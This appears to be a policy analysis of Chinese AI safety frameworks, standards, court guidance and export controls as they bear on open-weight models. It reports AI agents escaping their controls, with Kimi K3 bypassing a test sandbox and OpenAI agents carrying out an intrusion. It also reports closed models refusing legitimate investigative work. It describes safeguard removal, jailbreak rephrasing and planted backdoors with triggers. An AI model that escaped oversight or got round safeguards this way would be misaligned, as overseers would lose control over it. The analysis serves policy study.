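Another solution is to grade an open model by its worst plausible use. This would take misuse seriously but push most capable open models towards the top of the scale. Regulators would then have to either restrict models that the government wants companies to publish or explain why an "extremely serious" risk was acceptable.

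Tse and colleagues suggest something in between. They recommend that developers set the level of capability that triggers concern lower for open models than for closed ones, because filters and restricted access reduce some of the risk from a closed model but not from an open one. Their guide considers the model's abilities and the setting in which it runs, but also where a threat might come from and how well society could withstand it. TC260's three factors include neither the attacker nor society's defences, though both matter a good deal for open models. A new hacking tool, for example, does less damage in a country whose hospitals keep good backups.

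TC260 wants sector regulators to adapt the grades to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer find the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", but a banking regulator could make it concrete for banks, and a health ministry could do the same for hospitals. Publishing a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector, so it could easily be left out unless the CAC or TC260 itself works out how the grades apply to it.

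### From framework to standards

Ten days after publishing Framework 2.0, TC260 sought drafters for the grading standard, whose title SESEC gives as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "Application" suggests that TC260 intended to grade applications and not the model weights themselves. Such a standard would naturally cover the electricity company's system, but it is much less clear that it would cover model weights posted for download.

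An invitation to drafters comes early in a standard's development, before companies have a text to comment on. If TC260 issues this one as a recommended standard, as it does with most of its standards, companies will have to comply only if they declare that they follow it.

What happened after Framework 1.0 gives some indication of what may follow. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content in TC260's January 2025 plan had taken effect by October 2025. Nine months is fast for a technical standard, which supports their expectation that guidance will quickly become firm requirements.

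Labelling may be an unusually favourable case, however. It helps the authorities control what circulates online, which has long been the CAC's main concern, and it does not require any company to hold back a product. A standard that discouraged the release of certain weights would have neither advantage. Even the labelling standards have a gap for open models, which users can easily run without labels.

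The CAC did not hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and Geopolitechs describes the government as having grown much more cautious about regulating AI. On this account, the CAC maintains its influence through TC260 and the yearly framework. Sheehan and Singer treat a framework mainly as a preview of future requirements, whereas Geopolitechs treats it partly as a way for the regulator to stay involved without imposing any. Both views can be true of different risks. Labelling moved quickly from plan to standard, while the response to malicious models remained a recommendation for more assessment.

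### Domestic guidance or diplomacy?

How seriously to take the open-source clauses also depends on whom TC260 wrote them for. If it wrote mainly for foreign governments, the clauses may be there to reassure countries that use Chinese models. If it wrote for Chinese officials and companies, the clauses are more likely to reflect what TC260 thinks and may later require.

Decent evidence supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 presented the first framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it published official English translations of both versions. Geopolitechs notes that the second version calls for international rules through the United Nations, the G20, BRICS and other bodies. In the announcement translated by Geopolitechs, an official of CNCERT-CC, the computer emergency centre that organised the drafting, spoke of governance across borders and of sharing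 the benefits of AI with all humanity. Lin stresses global consensus and China's commitment to multilateral cooperation.

According to Jiang, Hong Yanqing similarly wrote in his commentary that the framework's measures for labelling and tracing AI-generated content match the approaches of the United States and the European Union, and he saw them as a sign of China's willingness to cooperate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Framework 2.0 among the governance initiatives that offer voluntary guidance on general-purpose AI.

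Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience. They note that the CAC presented it at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week. China used the UN meetings to launch a rather vague initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. The first framework had also led to Chinese standards within months, and the call for drafters of the grading standard went out almost immediately. In their view, China offers the document to other countries as an example, not as preparation for any particular agreement.

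The domestic reading seems the stronger of the two, mainly because a text meant only for display abroad would not need a grading system for sector regulators or an invitation to draft a technical standard. But not every clause necessarily carries the same weight at home. Within two weeks, TC260 gave the grading system a route into Chinese practice. For malicious models it recommended only stronger assessment, which Chinese developers could carry out in full and still publish everything they had planned to. Sheehan and Singer judged at the time that Beijing gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both its statements and its actions.

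## Framework 3.0 (September 2026): removable safeguards named as a weakness of open models

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. In it, the committee wrote for the first time that an open model can lose its safeguards after release, and that no fix can then reach every copy. Both points are in clause 2.1.1(b) of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on unreliable safety mechanisms. The clause is second in the list of risks inherent in models, after "hallucination", the tendency of models to invent facts.

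The new version focuses more on agents (AI systems that act on their own) than on open models. TC260 says in the preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, makes cyberattacks more automated, and has begun to speed up its own improvement. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, also sees the attention to agents as the main change, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). An appendix on managing agents fills about nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with about two for the technical measures against all inherent risks.

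### Removed, weakened or bypassed

Clause 2.1.1(b) begins with a problem that any model can have. TC260 writes that a model does not internalise safety norms if its developer does too little alignment during training. Such a model learns what forbidden requests usually look like, but not much about why it should refuse them. It might therefore refuse a plain request for ransomware but comply when the user asks in another language or presents the request as a scene in a novel.

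TC260 adds that someone may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms. Deliberate retraining removes them, careless retraining may weaken them, and a reworded request bypasses them without changing the weights.

The framework lists bypassed safeguards among the shortcomings of open models. People bypass the safeguards of closed models too, but the company running a closed service can find the phrases that defeat its refusals in its logs, block them and suspend accounts. Someone with a private copy of an open model can try thousands of phrases unobserved, and any that works will keep working on that copy. The clause ends with this lack of "global" updates and repairs, which makes all the other weaknesses of an open model last longer.

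The opening sentence about training does not quite fit the rest, because better alignment makes a model harder to trick but does little to stop later training from removing that alignment. A developer who read only the opening sentence might conclude that more safety training would solve the problem.

TC260 also does not specify who removes the safeguards. The clause describes a property of open models, not an act, so it covers a safety researcher, a careless company or a criminal. No clause in Framework 1.0 covered the criminal who retrained a downloaded model to write ransomware, but this one does. It also differs from the Framework 2.0 warning that Sheehan and Singer singled out, which is about criminals who train "malicious models".

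The position of the clause also matters because TC260 addresses inherent risks with a separate group of technical measures (section 3.1) and has guidelines for model developers (section 5.1). If removable safeguards are an inherent risk, the developer is the natural party to address them, before anyone misuses the model.

### The complaint against closed models

TC260 criticises closed models too, between its sentence on training and its sentence on open models. It says that their developers design the safety mechanisms alone, and that the rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. It also says that users cannot adjust the mechanisms, which are poor at telling situations apart.

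A case from July 2026 illustrates the last two complaints. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models for download, wanted to analyse an intrusion by OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted US models were less useful for the work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Investigators have to ask how an attack works, and those questions can resemble an attacker's.

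The weaknesses of open and closed models both stem from who can change the safeguards. TC260 faults closed models because only the vendor can adjust their safeguards, and open models because anyone can remove theirs. These criticisms are compatible, since an investigator and a gang want different things. But the two may make the same technical change. A security analyst who retrains a model to discuss malware freely ends up with much the same model as a malware writer who does so.

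The weaknesses otherwise differ in whom they harm and how easily they can be fixed. A closed model's refusal of legitimate work harms a customer who can look for another supplier, while a gang that removes an open model's safeguards harms people who never chose to use it. The vendor of a closed model could publish its rules, admit auditors or relax the limits for customers whose identity it has verified. A government could order the vendor to make these changes, but no order could recover open weights that people have already downloaded.

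For misuse, the clause's parallel between opacity and removable safeguards makes the two problems look more alike than they are, because an unverified filter may still work, but a refusal stops working once someone has trained it away. Opacity does matter for misuse, since outsiders who can't audit a vendor's filters can't confirm that the filters stop someone who wants to make a nerve agent. The most charitable reading of the clause is probably that people who depend on a safeguard need good grounds for relying on it, and that they may lack those grounds with both open and closed models.

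TC260 does not rank the weaknesses, so the clause does not support the view that companies should keep their models closed. Officials who want to restrict open weights and companies that want to publish them could each quote half of it. This balance matches the principles at the start of the framework, where TC260 gives development and safety equal weight but calls innovation the "first priority". A month earlier, Webster had described the same habit in the government, which recognises that development and safety can conflict and insists on having both.

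There may also be a political reason for the pairing. The Straits Times reported that the day before the release, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models might endanger China's critical infrastructure. His examples, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, are both closed models. However, TC260 names no country or company in the clause, and its complaints about opacity also apply to the closed models that Chinese firms sell.

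### Altered weights and planted backdoors

Clause 2.1.1(c) mostly concerns attacks through a model's input. An attacker may bypass the model's guardrails by crafting examples that it misreads or by inserting malicious instructions into a text. TC260 adds that attackers may tamper with the weights directly or plant backdoors.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an open model without breaking into a company's servers. They could download a popular programming model, train it to insert a security hole whenever the user mentions a certain bank, and upload the result under a similar name. The attack would harm people who install that copy, and the original developer has no access to their machines.

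The clause fits the ransomware writer less well, because he is not attacking the copy on his own computer and has no use for a backdoor in it. His retraining belongs under clause 2.1.1(b). TC260 has also moved theft to clause 2.1.4(a), which treats stolen weights as a possible result of flaws in chips and computing platforms. Framework 1.0 had grouped theft, tampering and backdoors as harms to a model's owner. Separating them makes sense, because better security on a company's servers prevents theft but does nothing about a doctored copy on a download site.

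Backdoors are hard to find. Nobody can spot one by reading a file of several billion numbers, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger may ask thousands of questions and get only normal answers. A company can detect a doctored copy of the original model by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. This check doesn't help with the many modified versions that people openly offer as their own work, which are supposed to differ from the original.

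Wang Zhiwei is a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to draft Framework 3.0. He said in China Central Television's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He may not have meant whole models by "components", because TC260 uses the word in clause 2.1.4(b) for software such as development frameworks, libraries and plug-ins.

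### The spread of hacking ability

In clause 2.2.3(a), TC260 says that AI greatly lowers the technical threshold for cyberattacks. An attacker with a capable model that does not refuse can carry out a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language, or even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Such attacks can be larger, longer and harder to notice. Framework 3.0 gives the threat to cybersecurity its own heading and three clauses, up from a single clause on the abuse of AI for cyberattacks in Framework 1.0.

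TC260 does not distinguish between open and closed models in clause 2.2.3(a), though only a closed model has a vendor who might notice the attack. Together, clauses 2.1.1(b) and 2.2.3(a) cover most of the ransomware case, including the retraining that Framework 1.0 left out.

The next clause, 2.2.3(b), could serve as an argument for open models. TC260 warns there that defences based on fixed rules and known samples are falling behind, and that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capabilities. If only a few companies or countries have the best models, everyone else is at a disadvantage in defending against them. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers similarly argue that security teams can inspect an open-weight model, modify it and run it for defence. The Hugging Face investigation supports their argument. The newspaper also cites experts who warn that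 people can modify and redistribute open-weight models with little oversight.

Both sides have a point, and much depends on how quickly defenders can act. A large security firm can immediately use a new open model to look for weaknesses in its clients' systems. A hospital that learns of a weakness has to test the patch and install it without interrupting its wards, while an attacker needs to find only one unpatched machine. An open release may therefore help the best-prepared defenders but leave the hospital worse off, at least for a while.

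Clause 2.2.3(c) concerns agents that attack other systems on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. In a box beside the clause, TC260 names three conditions that allow this: insufficient constraints on the model's behaviour, poor isolation in a "sandbox" (a closed-off environment for running software) and inadequate real-time monitoring. A company that runs its own model can work on all three. The developer of an open-weight model supplies only the constraints, which users can remove. Whoever runs the copy has to provide the isolation and monitoring, and even experts can fail at this. In August 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

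### What is known of the countermeasures

TC260 sets out its responses in sections 3 (technical measures), 4 (policy) and 5 (guidelines). Section 3 again pairs measures with risks. Section 3.1 covers inherent risks, such as removable safeguards, and 3.2 covers risks in application, such as cyberattacks. The description of these sections below relies on official commentary, not the clauses themselves, so the framework may well include measures that the commentary omits.

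The most specific description comes from a state television interview with Wen, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The interviewer said that Framework 3.0 strengthens open-source ecosystem safety and supply chain management, and that it draws "red lines" by specifying prohibited acts in downloading and using open models. "Red lines" here means forbidden acts, whereas in AI safety the term often refers to levels of risk. The English excerpts in China Daily include the ecosystem and the supply chain but not the prohibitions.

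Rules for downloaders would be a real change from Framework 1.0, which advised users on protecting themselves. Unlike a filter or an account ban, a prohibition applies to the person wherever the model runs. How much it adds depends on which acts TC260 chose to prohibit, and the interviewer did not list them. A ban only on using open models for fraud or hacking would mostly repeat the criminal law. A ban on removing safeguards would cover people whom the criminal law may not, such as a hobbyist who posts a model without refusals and leaves others to misuse it, but it would need an exception for safety researchers.

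Testing gets the most attention in the commentary. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, told China Central Television that the framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Under Chinese standards, outside evaluators and security researchers would also test and audit open models, according to The Straits Times.

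None of these statements settles whether anyone must test a model with its safeguards removed. Wang wants the strength of guardrails tested, which is a different test. If a model refused 990 of a thousand requests for malware, that would show that the intact model resists fairly well. Before publishing the weights, a developer also needs to know how good the malware would be if someone trained the refusals away. DeepSeek has since adopted a partial version of testing without safeguards for its more capable models, with the filters and detection on its servers switched off, as 数码风物志 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek首次划定AI安全红线，以后顶尖模型都不能随便开源了吗？*.

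A broader safety duty could lead to conditions on release. China Central Television reports that companies should build safety requirements into the design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal of their products. If "launch" includes posting weights online, a regulator could ask what a company did before it posted them. "Withdrawal" has little meaning for an open model, because people can keep using it after the company stops supporting it. The guidelines in section 5 have the same four stages as Framework 2.0, from research to use, and none of the headings is about publication.

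The conditions could also depend on the model. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the risks of open weights against their benefits. Framework 3.0 has an appendix on grading risks, but the three factors TC260 names are the same as in 2025 and suit finished applications better than published weights. Companies can also release a model in stages, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September.

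The "open-source ecosystem" would naturally include the websites that host models. If they had to take down versions that uploaders advertise as free of refusals, casual offenders would find it harder to get one, although copies already on private computers would remain. The commentary mentions no such duty. It does mention traceability, which China Central Television lists with safety testing and content identification as an ability that China should develop. That could mean tracing a fake video to the service that produced it, or an altered model to its source. Investigators can sometimes tell from a model's weights that it descends from another model, but not who altered it.

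Help after an attack may be the least controversial measure. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told the broadcaster that industry bodies could pass incident reports to users and security companies. Like the incident sharing in Framework 1.0, this would help whatever kind of model the attacker had used.

### The three versions compared

The table lists each framework's main clauses on altered and misused models. For Framework 3.0, it includes only the responses officials have described.

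| Version and clause | Risk | Who causes it | Countermeasure | Does it survive the download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3.1.1(d) | Theft of weights, tampering and backdoors | Outside attackers | Secure development standards | In part: early repairs last, but users can retrain the model |
| 1.0, 3.2.1(d) | Cyberattacks with AI | Attackers | Protection of the running model | No |
| 1.0, 3.2.1(e) | Flaws that pass to models built on another | The original developer, by mistake | Protection of the running model and controls on its output | Only if the new operator keeps them |
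| 2.0, open-source defects | The same, with open models named | The original developer, by mistake | Assessment of how flaws spread | Repairs before release last |
| 2.0, "malicious models" | Retraining of open models for crime | Criminals | The same assessment | No |
| 3.0, 2.1.1(b) | Loss of safeguards, with no repair for every copy | Nobody named | Unconfirmed; an official wants regular tests of guardrails | A test can inform the decision to publish but cannot protect a copy |
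| 3.0, 2.1.1(c) | Altered weights and backdoors | Attackers | Unconfirmed; the same official wants tests for backdoors in components | Yes, if the person who downloads a model can run them |
| 3.0, 2.2.3(a) | Spread of the ability to carry out cyberattacks | Attackers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

In Framework 2.0, TC260 identified who might misuse open-source models and why. In clause 2.1.1(b) of Framework 3.0, it described how they could do it, by removing the models' safeguards. This is more useful for writing a technical standard because a laboratory can test whether safeguards are removable, but not what a model's future owners will intend. The laboratory can train a copy of the model for a few hours on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then check whether the copy still refuses such requests.

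The results from Waterloo and FAR.AI suggest, however, that a standard that failed every model with removable refusals would fail practically all of them. A workable standard would also have to measure how much harm a model could do once its refusals were removed. It might pass a small model that writes clumsy phishing emails but fail one that can break into a well-defended network.

### Safety measures that grow with the risk

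Framework 3.0 has no more legal force than its predecessors. In the interview that 华侨网 reproduces, Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure the companies they supervise, and he expects companies that follow it to win customers' trust as well. Both incentives influence developers in China. A hospital choosing between two downloadable models, for example, might prefer the one whose developer has published its safety tests. Both incentives have little influence on an anonymous user abroad who has already downloaded the weights.

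The interviewer also asked Wen how to balance safety with development, immediately after mentioning the rules on open models. Wen answered that the balance is not fixed, and that safety measures should become stricter if a high risk is discovered during innovation and can be lighter if the risk is low. He does not think this will hold innovation back, because innovation without safety does more damage.

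This approach suits a service that a company continues to run, because the company can tighten the filters if it finds that its chatbot is helping hackers. It also suits the regulatory sandboxes that TC260 recommends, in which companies try out new uses of AI under supervision and can correct their mistakes. The approach is harder to apply to published weights. If misuse is discovered after publication, it is too late for that model, and the regulator can be stricter only with the next one. The company and the regulator would have to judge the risk before publication, when they know least about what people will do with the model.

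## Binding rules on AI services and technology exports: do they reach a company that only publishes weights?

China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public as a service, so a company that only publishes weights falls largely outside them. Two documents from autumn 2026 come closer to regulating publication itself, though both make generous allowances for open source. The Supreme People's Court told judges how to decide who is liable for harm caused with AI, and the commerce ministry proposed export controls that would treat the release of some weights as an export.

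### The Interim Measures and the filing of models

The CAC and six other agencies issued China's main regulation on generative AI in July 2023. In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Article 2 applies the regulation to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a bank that runs a model only for its own staff is exempt.

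Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that offers such a service, whether through a chatbot or a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Providers are responsible for what their models generate. When they find illegal content, Article 14 requires them to stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end their access, keep records and report the violation. Apart from the retraining, all these steps take place on the provider's servers.

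Article 17 also requires providers of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a safety assessment and file with the CAC before launch. The CAC has read this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The company assesses its own service and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them before the national office does. In practice, a company waits for acceptance before it opens the service to the public, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests mere notification. A product that only sends requests to another company's filed model can go through a simpler registration with the provincial office. The duty to file arises from offering a service, even though people commonly speak of "filing a model".

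### The tests in GB/T 45654-2025

The Interim Measures contain no numerical tests, but TC260 set some in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax among the drafting organisations, so publishers of open-weight models helped to write the tests.

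The standard centers on 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from subversion to pornography, nine are forms of discrimination, and twelve concern business misconduct or violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
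| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

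The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The test must include questions on China's political system, history and heroes, among other subjects.

The 90% figure is the most relevant one for open models because it applies to the model's own output, before a filter or any other program processes it. The test therefore measures safeguards built into the model, which people download along with the weights. It is fairly lenient, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The standard also tests the model only in its original state, not after someone has trained the refusals away.

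The list of risks has no entry for malware or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It does include promotion of terrorism, harm to national security and a catch-all for other illegal content, so an assessor could include questions about malware or these weapons. But the minimum question counts for each risk total only 1,130 of the required 2,000, and a company could fill the whole bank without asking about ransomware. The checks on training data use nearly the same list, so a collection of microbiology papers useful to a weapons maker would probably pass. In Framework 1.0, released seven months before the standard, TC260 had recommended excluding weapons data. The difference fits Sheehan and Singer's observation that China's binding AI rules have mainly served to control politically sensitive content.

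Two other clauses matter for models that people run themselves. One requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which is useful when a company has downloaded a model from an unfamiliar source. The other requires a provider that installs a model on phones or other devices to include a keyword filter and a log on the device and to send out security updates. TC260 expects some safeguards to work away from the provider's servers. But those safeguards depend on an official app around the model, which a bare file of weights does not have.

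### How a voluntary standard gains force

GB/T 45654-2025 is formally voluntary, but it gets much of its force from its introduction, which describes it as support for filing and registration. Article 17 requires a safety assessment but does not define a safe service, so the officials who review the assessment need some way to judge it.

A company that wants to launch a chatbot whose answers are acceptable only 85% of the time could, in principle, argue that its service is safe by some other measure. Improving the model is usually easier, because the company would otherwise have to persuade officials of the CAC, which also guides the committee that wrote the standard, and would lose customers to rivals while it argued.

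CSET's editor doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Even full enforcement would affect only companies that need the CAC to accept a filing, so a laboratory with no service to file can treat the standard as voluntary.

### A company that runs another developer's open model

If a start-up downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on medical questions and offers the result to the Chinese public in an app, the start-up is the provider under the Interim Measures. It must file the service, monitor what users enter, suspend those who repeatedly ask for illegal content and take responsibility for the output. The developer of the original model has no duties under the Measures for this app.

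The start-up can test answers and refusals on its own copy. It cannot easily run the training-data tests, because the developer published only the weights. It can examine the medical questions it added, but for the trillions of words used to train the original model, it has to rely on what the developer says, or on the developer's own filing if there is one.

A TC260 technical document of February 2024 required providers that build on another company's foundation model to use one that the authorities have on file. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard based on that document, has no such clause. It only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use, and makes the corresponding test optional. Article 7 of the Interim Measures still requires foundation models to come from lawful sources, without further detail.

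Dropping the clause made it easier to build on foreign models and on models from Chinese laboratories that run no service. It also removed an indirect way of regulating publishers. If Chinese start-ups could have used only filed models, a laboratory that wanted them as users would have had good reason to complete a filing for its model, even though no rule required it.

It is also unclear which procedure the start-up needs. The simpler registration suits an app that sends requests to a service that has already been filed, where the provider's filters remain in place. The start-up runs its own altered copy, which differs somewhat from the model the CAC reviewed, so a full filing seems the more cautious choice.

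### A company that only uploads weights

A laboratory that trains a model and posts the weights for download, but offers no chatbot or API, develops the technology without offering generated content to the public. The exemption in Article 2 therefore appears to apply. If it does, the laboratory has no duty to assess the model or file it before publication.

The standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI "in the form of interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", and a download page is neither kind of interface. The definition therefore gives weak support to the argument that a laboratory provides a service by publishing weights, even though anyone in China can download them and generate text within the hour. The "etc." leaves officials some room, but using it to regulate every upload would be a large step. The CAC could act more openly by writing a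 separate duty for publishers, perhaps under the cybersecurity and data laws that Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* identifies as the basis for the existing regulation.

The exemption is narrower in practice because large publishers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also run chatbots. Those chatbots must give acceptable answers, and much of the safety training the companies do for them ends up in the weights they publish. But the rules do not require a company to file before it publishes weights, and it may publish a version that it never offers as a service.

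### A user who alters a downloaded copy

The ransomware writer from the earlier example downloads a model at home, trains it to stop refusing requests and uses it alone. The Interim Measures do not apply to him because he offers no service to anyone, and neither they nor the standard prohibits removing a model's refusals. Criminal law applies once he makes or spreads ransomware. Zhou Jiahai, head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, says in 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) that courts will firmly punish people who deliberately use AI for crimes against national security, citizens' rights or social order.

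If he posts the altered weights, his position under the Interim Measures is much like the laboratory's, and neither text requires the download site to look for models without refusals. If he opens the altered model to the Chinese public as a chatbot, he becomes a provider and could hardly pass the refusal test. A gang that keeps its model to itself has no duties under these rules and is much harder for a regulator to find than an operator who advertises a service.

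### Civil liability

Victims may also seek compensation in court. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. According to the court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (最高人民法院, 2026), the opinion guides judges in applying existing laws such as the Civil Code.

The general rule is liability for fault, unless a law provides otherwise. In 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, says judges assessing fault should consider how people use the system, how autonomous it is, how open the developer has been about it, how far its risks extend, and whether prevention was technically possible. If a hospital sued the developer of a model used in a ransomware attack, it would have to show that the developer had been careless, and the central question would probably be whether prevention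 was technically possible. The developer could argue that nobody knows how to stop users from removing a model's refusals. The hospital could respond that the developer could have tested the model with its refusals removed, or kept the weights private.

The opinion also has a clause on open-source AI software, which the lawyer You Yunting quotes in full in 虎嗅网's *最高院出台新规* (2026). Judges should weigh the type of licence, its restrictions, the safety measures and the amount of disclosure, and give developers and providers an "appropriate" exemption. These factors also apply to later developers, which would include people who modify a model and pass it on. The clause gives stronger protection to people who provide code modules for AI development free of charge and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks. A court may find them not liable when others use the modules to infringe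 someone's rights.

It is unclear how much of this protection covers open weights. It applies to "some code modules" needed to develop AI software, which describes a software library better than a finished model with billions of parameters. The clause is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so a judge might apply it to a copyright claim but not to a hospital's losses. Even when all the conditions are met, the court "may" exempt the developer but does not have to.

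You assumes that the clause covers models, and he checked the licences of several. The licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 contain brief disclaimers, and Qwen3.8-27B's has somewhat longer ones, but he found no account of functions or risks in any of them. He thinks the licences may fail the court's condition and expects companies to rewrite them soon. However, the clause he quotes does not require the explanation to be in the licence, so a technical report published with the model might be enough.

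Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and the rule of law at Tsinghua University, justified the exemption on state television by saying that open-source developers give their work away and cannot control what others make of it (浙江在线, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026). A week later, in Framework 3.0, TC260 listed much the same lack of control as a safety weakness of open models. The two views are compatible if the law judges a developer by what it could do before release, when it still had complete control. The opinion leans toward that approach for copyright. In 刘's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), Li Jian, a senior judge of the court, explains that liability should match a party's ability to control the content and its duty of care.

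The disclosure condition could encourage better testing, because a developer has to know a model's risks to explain them. But it may also make careful developers wary of testing. A developer that reports its model can write working ransomware once its refusals are removed has disclosed the risk, but it has also given a hospital suing over an attack evidence that it knew. A developer that never ran the test would have less to explain in court. The effect will depend largely on whether judges treat a failure to test as a fault in itself.

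The clause applies awkwardly to people who modify models. A hobbyist who posts a version labeled "no refusals" has, in a sense, publicly explained its function and its main risk. A judge would presumably count the deliberate removal of safeguards against the hobbyist, since safety measures are among the factors, but the text leaves this unclear.

The opinion is stricter about services. If a victim notifies a provider that its chatbot is producing content that violates personal rights such as reputation or privacy, the provider must promptly take measures such as stopping that output, or share responsibility for the damage. A user who maliciously induces such content is also liable. A publisher of weights can receive the same notice but cannot stop a copy running on someone else's computer. According to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the court's judicial committee wanted judges,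 when the opinion was being drafted, to restrain developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, but the open-source clause works against that aim for companies that give their models away.

### The release of weights as an export

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited or restricted technology exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries' announcement, 商务部 (2026), cites the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. These laws and regulations give the ministries a clearer legal basis for controlling the transfer of a model abroad than the CAC has for controlling its publication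 at home.

The draft would prohibit the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and of large-model technology trained on China's most sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies, including AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities, would need an export licence.

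荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that, for large models in general, the restrictions would apply only to the core technology of a model that took at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but would be covered because it is in the top ten.

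Most of these models would still fall outside the controls, because the draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek has published the full weights of V4 Pro, and 荣 concludes that the rules will not really restrict that model or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption does not cover it.

Export controls could, however, apply to a model that a company has not yet published. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, so a company could export almost as soon as it reported the release. This implies that publishing restricted technology counts as exporting it. Framework 1.0 left open whether posting weights was a form of "external provision" subject to export controls, and the draft suggests that it would be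 for the largest models. This is the only rule here that would give a company a procedure to follow because it publishes weights. As the ministry describes it, the procedure would notify the government of a release but would not involve a safety review.

The commerce ministry cites misuse as a reason for the controls. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). But the item in the draft sounds like a specialised attack tool. A general programming model that writes malware only after someone has retrained it may not count as one, and the ransomware writer would not need anything more specialised than that model.

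The rules on private deals also fit poorly with a concern about misuse. If a Chinese company installed a restricted closed model in a foreign bank's data centre, it would normally need an export licence, even though it would know the bank and could bind it by contract. If it published the same weights worldwide, the licence would be automatic. Access through an API or an app would need no licence, which makes more sense for safety because the company keeps its filters and can close accounts.

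The order is easier to understand if the main aim is to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Such a sale gives one foreign rival exclusive ownership, whereas an open release leaves Chinese firms with the same weights as everyone else.

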